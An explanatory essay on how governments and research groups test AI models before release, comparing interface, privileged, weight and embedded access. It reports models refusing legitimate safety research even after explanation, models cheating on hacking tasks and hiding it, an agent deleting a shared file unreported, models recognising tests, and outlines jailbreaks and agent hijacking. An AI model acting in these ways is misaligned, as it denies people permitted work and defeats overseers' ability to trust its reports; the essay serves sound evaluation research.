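# Embedded and arm's-length government testing of AI models: what each kind of access finds and misses

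## Who tests AI models before release, and what they are allowed to see

A pre-deployment test examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but in recent years outsiders, mainly government institutes and small research groups, have done some of it too. The developer gives them access to the model for a few days to a few weeks. They test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them, and, increasingly, whether it deceives the people it works for. What they can find depends a good deal on what the developer lets them see, and the terms of access differ so much that two "independent tests" may have very little in common.

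*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote after about a year of work, gives the clearest account of how this testing is done. The institute's staff write and review tests in advance so that they can run them as soon as a model arrives. Some tests are sets of questions, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Others give the model tools and a task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. In the most laborious studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the testers compare their results with those of people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

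How much of this testing gets done depends on the time available. The institute estimates that the automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work. A full examination with expert red teaming takes several weeks. Developers do not always allow that much time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough for the automated tests and little else. The institute considers the science too immature for anyone to declare a system safe, even after a full examination.

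A low score is also hard to interpret. A model that fails a question about weapons may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but refuse to answer, in which case anyone who gets around the refusal can still obtain it. This is one big reason testers ask for more access than ordinary users get.

### The evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its team since November 2023. It concentrates on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, models that act on their own, effects on society, and safeguards. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, appears in most of the literature as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under 2024 and 2026 agreements with developers.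 According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, it has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research.

The private groups mentioned most often are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. METR is a US non-profit that evaluates models and, more recently, the companies that make them. On its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an organisation for evaluating the risks of "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their makers' aims but do not. According to a July 2026 entry in its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while seeming to cooperate). It compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints,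 which are versions of a model saved during training.

There is some dispute over whether governments should do this work at all. AISI argues that they should because they can bring national security expertise that private groups lack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to move at the industry's pace. Several of them work for such bodies, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their point about hiring is still hard to dismiss, given the state of the American centre.

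### What a developer can hand over

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might use. Some concern the model itself, including permission to send it inputs, versions with few safeguards, the means to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) and the numbers inside it. Others are test results, logs and records of computing use. The list also includes board minutes, staff interviews, seats in meetings and casual conversations with employees.

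AISI's list of requests is shorter. It wants the version meant for release and a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model through an interface, talk regularly with the engineers who know the model best, and see the results of the company's own tests. Finally, it wants guarantees that the company will not log the test questions, because they are no longer useful for testing a model that has trained on them.

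Most writers classify access using four "box" terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took three of them from software testing and added the fourth. The terms need some background. A language model consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When the model reads a text, it computes further numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. Gradients measure how the result would change if someone slightly changed an input or a weight.

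With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run test sets, handwritten attacks, and automated attacks that work by trial and error. *Grey-box* access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell whether an attempt is getting closer to working, even while the model still refuses. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. The evaluator can then use gradients to search for damaging inputs automatically, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, or retrain the model to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability.

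*Outside-the-box* access gives evaluators information about the model beyond the model itself: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, and the company's internal findings. It can be combined with the other kinds of access. Even evaluators who have the weights need it to learn how the company tested the model.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model through the company's interface but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows. It looks like an obvious compromise because companies worry most about theft.

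Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on black-box testing alone. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and miss rare failures. Testers who see only the final answer cannot tell whether the model behaved well or a separate filter caught its output. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that people need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit properly.

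Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should get. The evidence it produces is indisputably about the system itself, and the same test works on systems with very different internals. Black-box testing is also cheap enough to repeat often and does not expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur grant that it cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly over how often the benefits of extra access outweigh its drawbacks. For the most advanced models, where a rare failure could do great harm, Casper and colleagues make the stronger case.

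Papers differ on which items belong to each level of access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. The access table in Brundage and colleagues puts fine-tuning and helpful-only models in the "outside-the-box" category, with training data and organisational records. It lists the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, which companies often hide or summarise) as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat the helpful-only model and, sometimes, the chain of thought as part of black-box access. Casper and colleagues' classification of fine-tuning seems sounder, since fine-tuning probes the model and gives an evaluator no information about the company. A helpful-only model is hard to place in any of these schemes because it gives the evaluator a different model to test, not a deeper view of the same one. When someone reports "grey-box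 access", it is therefore useful to ask which items were included.

### Depth, breadth and place

Evaluations differ in how deeply the evaluator can see into the model, how much it can see of the organisation, and where its staff work. Seeing the organisation includes knowing who reviews the alarms, what the internal tests found, and which permissions the company's own AI agents have. People often confuse where the staff work with what they can see, because "inside the company" sounds like "allowed to see everything".

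Time also matters, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as one of three aspects of access, alongside model access and model information. They propose three access levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) through AL2 to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). Such levels are useful in contracts, but they don't suit the many evaluators who see a lot of the model and little of the company, or the reverse.

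A tester's location does not determine how much access they have to a model. A tester who works in the developer's office but can only send prompts to the model has black-box access. Her results should be no better than those of a colleague who sends the same prompts from home, and calling her work an "on-site evaluation" would lead readers to overrate it. Someone who downloads gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, can trace its activations and retrain it freely, which is the deepest access to a model possible. That person may never have met anyone from OpenAI and knows nothing about how the company monitors the models it uses internally.

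Real engagements can be almost as lopsided. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could read transcripts of what the company's AI agents had done and ask how OpenAI had compiled the data. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not query the model involved. Although they were on site, they had less use of that model than an outside tester with an interface would have had. Outside evaluators can also receive internal information. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal test results and descriptions of the company's safeguards before any evaluator had worked inside Anthropic on these terms.

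API-only access is remote black-box access through an application programming interface, the connection that outside programs use to send a model text and get text back. Privileged model access is also remote, but it includes things the public does not get, such as unreleased versions, versions without safeguards or the raw chain of thought. Weight access means the evaluator holds the model's weights or uses them directly. All three usually belong to arm's-length evaluation, in which outsiders work from their own premises and see only what the developer sends them.

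On-site access means only working on the developer's premises. A secondment is a temporary posting of an employee to another organisation. An embedded assessment is an evaluation by outsiders who have employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

| Arrangement | Depth into the model | Sight of the organisation | Where the staff sit |
|---|---|---|---|
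| API-only access | Inputs and outputs | Public documents | Own premises |
| Privileged model access | Special versions; sometimes raw reasoning or remote fine-tuning | Whatever the developer sends along | Own premises |
| Weight access | Everything | None by itself | Either |
| On-site access | Anything from prompts to weights | Anything from one room to full records | Developer's premises |
| Secondment | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | Host's premises |
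| Embedded assessment | What comparable employees have | Wide: systems, staff, documents | Usually developer's offices |

Where an evaluator works matters indirectly, because being on site can help them get access. A company may let a visitor read material on a company laptop in a locked room that it would never send over the internet. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main attractions of embedding, though they also acknowledge that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, as a remote employee does.

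### Who has done what so far

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues listed the deepest access they knew of at AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo, which consisted of testing through an interface, some non-public documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, one staff interview and private assurances from the companies. Government institutes and private groups had much the same access. Both tested what developers supplied, which was often the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this can be too late, because some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the company is using the model internally.

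The private groups were the first to get deeper access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and the six days at OpenAI followed in July and August. The chief executives of both companies have since pledged to host embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four, none of them a government body: Apollo, METR, Transluce (another research group) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

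It is doubtful that these pilots are embedded assessments in the full sense. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site with a fairly narrow task, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people inside for four months with a wider brief, from training to internal use, but under "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of partners but also says that the promise remains unmet. On the definitions above, at least the Transluce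 pilot looks closer to on-site access with a fixed assignment.

In published work, government institutes have still mostly tested models that developers supplied to them, while the embedded assessments have come from two non-profits, METR and Redwood. For-profit companies may soon do embedded work too, since Goodfire is on OpenAI's list. No embedded government team has published a report, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that no such team exists, at least in the United States. CAISI has stopped publishing, so the public would not learn from its reports if any of its staff worked inside an AI company.

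## Testing through an interface only

An outsider with API-only access sends text to a model and scores its replies. Some developers give AISI more, such as early access to a model or a version with different safeguards, but its testers still mostly send inputs through an interface. Independent rankings of commercial models use the same method.

### From task set to score

Suppose the testers want to know whether a model can break into a poorly defended computer. They set up a few dozen practice machines, hide a flag on each and write the instructions. The model cannot operate a computer by itself, so they also write a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the practice machine and returns the results. The exchange continues until the model submits the flag or uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

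Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It calculates the success rate on each task, then averages these rates across tasks. It bases the margin of error on how much the rates vary between tasks, because a model that solves one puzzle in all ten attempts may still fail a slightly different one.

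Testers also have to find the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance from the model, a process they call elicitation. Tuning these on the same tasks used for scoring would inflate the result, so the AI Security Institute tunes on one set of tasks and scores on another. It then compares the score with a baseline. On its biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38%, so a model that gets half of them right has done better than these experts did on average.

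A correct flag doesn't prove that a model solved a hacking task, because the model can get the flag without breaking into anything. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The other passes came from tricks such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. The harshest prompt against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

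An earlier CAISI check found far less of this in the logs of its own tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution three times and its o3 once, and none of the other models did. The two audits covered different models and counted in different ways, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. Still, a pass rate that no one has checked against the transcripts now deserves some suspicion.

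Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting when a model cheats. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. Outside testers can do this without the developer's help because they write the tasks and keep the transcripts.

### What the tests have found

API-only testing works well for claims that a single example can prove, such as that a model can do something or that a safeguard can fail. AISI's main result of this kind is that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests.

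AISI also timed how long an expert took to get two leading models to answer questions about biological misuse. For the first, finding and applying a publicly known jailbreak took ten minutes. The second, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. This is real progress, but it comes from only two models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get around, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

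AISI describes its access only in general terms. It had API access to checkpoints, in some cases before release or with different safeguards, and often could not fine-tune them. Its methods show more clearly what each result required. An expert can look for a jailbreak with an ordinary account, and can make the 40-fold comparison by timing the work on two accounts. To show that jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as unguarded ones, AISI also needed a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its finding that open-weight models quickly lose their safeguards required access to the weights. When AISI had access before release, the developer also had a chance to fix a vulnerability before the public could exploit it.

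Interface tests can also measure how often a model misbehaves. In July 2026 AISI published results on cheating in cyber tasks, with 475 runs for each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. With that many runs, each rate could be off by about two or three percentage points by chance, so the models with the highest and lowest rates probably do differ in how often they cheat, but those in between may not. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

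A much wider comparison appeared in December 2026. The AI security company Gray Swan runs 17 of its own safety benchmarks on new models as they come out and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

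OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, a gap far too wide to be chance. The ranking near the top is less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, but Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in only one scenario scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A customer could work around the first problem but not the second.

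The ranking of the models also depends on the hazard, so a customer who wants the safest model has to decide which hazards matter. Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection as well, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

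### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test in which nothing happened is much harder to learn from. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong, such as wiping a user's backups, in one run out of 10,000. The chance that this behaviour appears at least once in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%, so testers would miss it about nine times out of ten. If people then used the model a million times and the company kept the logs, those logs would contain about 100 cases.

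The same formula can also show how common a behaviour might be when testing finds no cases. A behaviour that occurs in about 0.3% of runs still has a 5% chance of escaping notice in 1,000 runs. Statisticians estimate this rate with the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of runs. A thousand-run test that finds no cases is therefore compatible with a fault that occurs nearly 3,000 times in a million uses.

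| Clean runs | Chance of having caught a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 475 | 4.6% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 2,700 | 24% | 0.11% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

Several of these numbers come from real tests. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task, and its cheating test used 475 runs per model. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and found no reasoning about it in the models' chains of thought. Even if the automated monitor never missed a case, sandbagging could still occur in about one run in 900. AISI accepts that models might also be sandbagging in ways it cannot detect.

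An outsider can get further down the table by paying for more runs. This is feasible when each run is a short question, but very expensive when each is a software task that takes hours. The company's million logs already contain the 100 bad cases, but someone still has to find them. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

Good testers look for the inputs most likely to cause trouble instead of sampling at random, and this can make a rare failure common in their tests. The search can still take many attempts. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break a set of models, and about three-quarters of the participants never broke any model. The most resistant model in the ranking, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. If every attempt on that model had the same chance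 of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test resembles real use, and often it does not. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR test in which a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but rates of this behaviour vary so much between task sets that a 0% rate on one is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

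A model can also behave differently when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who runs one agent at a time could therefore give a good mark to a model that behaves quite differently when a customer runs it in a team. Testers can find this problem through an interface alone if they think to look for it, because Vaid's method doesn't require access to the models' internals.

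Poor elicitation can also lead testers to miss an ability that the model has. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, without changing the model itself, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it needed with a basic scaffold. A determined attacker can spend longer than two weeks on this. Anthropic similarly warns that when one model fails less often than another in its audits for misbehaviour, the testers may not have found the setup that makes the better-looking model fail. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

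Safeguards make elicitation harder still. Before it released Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, Google DeepMind let outside groups, apparently including AISI, test them for dangerous capabilities. The testers got only versions with safety training, and Ultra also had safety filters. They could not fine-tune either model. A low score under those conditions is some evidence about what casual users could do with the model, but very little about what someone who bypasses the safeguards could do. At the time, outsiders rarely got even this much access to a leading company's models before release.

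What testers can find also depends on which version of the model they receive. A test of the final checkpoint comes too late to prevent problems that earlier checkpoints caused inside the company, and testers cannot use it to distinguish a model that never had a fault from one whose developer trained away the visible signs. The AI Security Institute has instead suggested testing during training, when a model overtakes the previous best, and again after major updates or when someone develops a new way to draw abilities out of existing models. Outsiders can run the later tests through a public interface, but they need the developer to give them access for the tests during training.

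### The case for API-only testing

Despite these weaknesses, an interface test examines what people use, which is the model together with its filters, its standing instructions and whatever else the company has put around it. Someone who studies only the weights learns more about the model, but may learn nothing about a filter that fails when a request is in Welsh. Testing through the public interface is therefore the right way to find out what a member of the public could now get out of a product.

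Other people can also repeat the test without anyone's permission, as Hoang (2026) did in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Hoang reran a blogger's experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the engine in none of five games. No use in five games rules out only rates above about 45%, but that is still a clear drop. The replication confirmed the original observation but weakened the obvious interpretation, because the model may have considered the engine part of its ability.

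Outsiders cannot always repeat a test. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Outsiders can check these results only with their own tests. A developer can also change a model after release, and then nobody can repeat a test on the old version unless the company keeps it available.

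The strongest argument for this kind of testing is that it depends little on the developer's goodwill. A company can close an account or forbid certain uses, but it does not choose the questions or approve the findings. Testers can still depend on developers financially. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

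This independence matters most for companies that don't invite evaluators in. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have pledged to host embedded evaluators, made the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. The two worst scores were for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs. An inspection scheme that relied on invitations could easily have missed both models.

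## Testing with special model versions and inside information

A cooperative developer can give outside testers much more than a user account. AISI, CAISI and METR have all tested models before release. In some cases, while working from outside the company, they have also received versions without safeguards, raw chains of thought and the designs of safety filters, and have met regularly with engineers. This is privileged model access, usually with some outside-the-box information.

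### What each kind of access is for

Testing an unreleased checkpoint may reveal no more than customers will see in the finished model, but it gives the developer time before release to fix what the testers find.

A helpful-only model lets testers find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or only declines to use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, gives an example. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, but it refused so many that its score would be 90% if every refusal counted as correct. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, so these answers alone cannot show whether Astra is above or below it, and OpenAI cautiously uses the higher figure. Testing a model that refuses less would narrow the gap between the two scores.

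On another test, predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, OpenAI ran both versions. The ordinary version's error score was 13.13 and the helpful-only version's was 12.58, both worse than the threshold of 9.40 (lower is better). Refusals therefore explain little of Astra's poor result on that test.

The raw chain of thought can help testers understand why a model did something. When AISI tested several models for sabotage in 2025, it had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. It found no case in which GPT-5 mentioned that it might be in a test. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 had no such suspicion, because models usually voice it in their reasoning, which AISI did not have in full, and GPT-5 also wrote little visible text while using tools.

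Testers who know how a safeguard is designed can better see where to attack it. Many safeguards include classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and score how likely it is to break the rules. A tester who can see the score knows when an attack is getting closer to working, while an ordinary user has to guess. If the developer also lets testers switch protections off one at a time, testers can tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

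Engineers can tell testers whether an odd result is a fault in the product or in the test, and can build a special configuration to find out. Testers may also get written information about the company. For example, METR has received answers to a risk questionnaire and accounts of incidents inside OpenAI. This information, which the company writes itself, is the only access on the list that concerns how the company behaves.

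### The safeguard tests of 2025

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other tools on a person's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections for the testers, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

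AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. OpenAI found tests of the whole product especially useful because they exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing each filter separately could have missed this problem, since every filter may work properly on the text that reaches it.

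By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that got past all the safeguards, and it set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. That is plausible, but account bans were turned off during the tests. AISI's work therefore shows that an attacker would trigger many warnings, but not that OpenAI would act on them in time.

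In July, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. Its staff used early access to learn how the system fitted together and later attacked the released product. They found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made both useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under some conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

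OpenAI does not report how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on, though it would have needed to fix the problem even at a much lower rate. Persistence made the difference here. With the same access, CAISI would have reported two harmless bugs if it had stopped after its first analysis.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to spot and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them versions ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added defences. They also had the safeguard designs, a list of known weaknesses, detailed content rules and live classifier scores, and were in touch with Anthropic daily at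 critical stages.

The government teams found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that attack. The teams also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

Nearly all these details come from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST does the same for CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so the flaws were probably real, but the companies do have a reason to publicise the ones they fixed. Both companies believe that deeper access made the testing more productive,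 but no equally skilled team ran the tests without it for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Testing Claude for sabotage

The safeguard tests covered what people could make a model do. AISI has also tested whether a model would sabotage safety research on its own initiative while working as an assistant in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

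The researchers simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in use inside Anthropic. To make the simulation realistic, they intercepted the requests that their own copy of Claude Code sent to Anthropic and copied its tools and usual behaviour. Another model ran the test, playing the user and inventing the results of each command. The tested model might be asked, for example, to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and it could quietly do the job badly. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the tested model worked alone, and whether it was changing itself or a different model. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, the model running the test could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

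They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few conversations, but people who reviewed a sample of these found that the models had given reasonable grounds for doing less than they could have.

The Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 refused many of the safety tasks, often because the research would reduce a model's autonomy or because they objected to helping train themselves. They refused about as often when the research concerned a different model. This is evidence against simple self-protection as the explanation, although a model might also object to working on its possible replacement.

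An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it prevents testers from seeing whether the model would have sabotaged the task. With so many refusals, a finding of "no sabotage" is weaker evidence than the number of conversations suggests. The refusals are also a practical problem for safety researchers, and AISI's staff encountered them in their ordinary work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because the text described these test scenarios. On another project, it agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The Opus 4.5 snapshot still refused after reading the same page.

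#### Did the models know it was a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so Souly and colleagues first counted how often each model's output mentioned the possibility of a test without prompting. With reasoning on, this happened in 17.1% of cases for the Opus 4.5 snapshot and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning off, the rates were 12.7% and 26.5%. These counts miss any cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

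The researchers therefore also took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, ran the same tasks through the simulation, and asked each model directly which of the two was the test. Most did no better than guessing, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. So the simulated office was fairly convincing, but the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often because the subject was so sensitive. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the institute has mostly solved the problem of unrealistic surroundings but not that of suspicious tasks.

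Souly and colleagues argue that even if a task makes the model suspicious, the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour at work, provided a real task of the same kind would make it equally suspicious. This is right, but it depends on real tasks inside an AI company resembling the ones in the test, and someone has to check that they do. AISI's records of real use came from its own office. Anthropic's records of Claude working on Anthropic's research would be a much better comparison, and this inside information would have improved the study most.

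Realistic settings may also become harder to simulate. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### When the model cheats

Even good access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

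The estimate comes from a curve fitted to the results of many tasks. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. METR had used this kind of measurement on GPT-5 in 2025, after four weeks of pre-release access, and found a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

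GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
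|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The results on long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses one half, and excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of those tasks. The middle interval therefore extends to more than five working years. The usual rule is also unsatisfactory, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

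More access to the model would probably not have solved this problem. The chain of thought can help a tester catch cheating, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done without cheating. Clearer instructions and tasks that are harder to cheat on would help more. METR controls both, although rewriting and rerunning long tasks takes time.

Inside information did help METR reach a broader conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It was therefore relying partly on the company's measurements where its own had failed.

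### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

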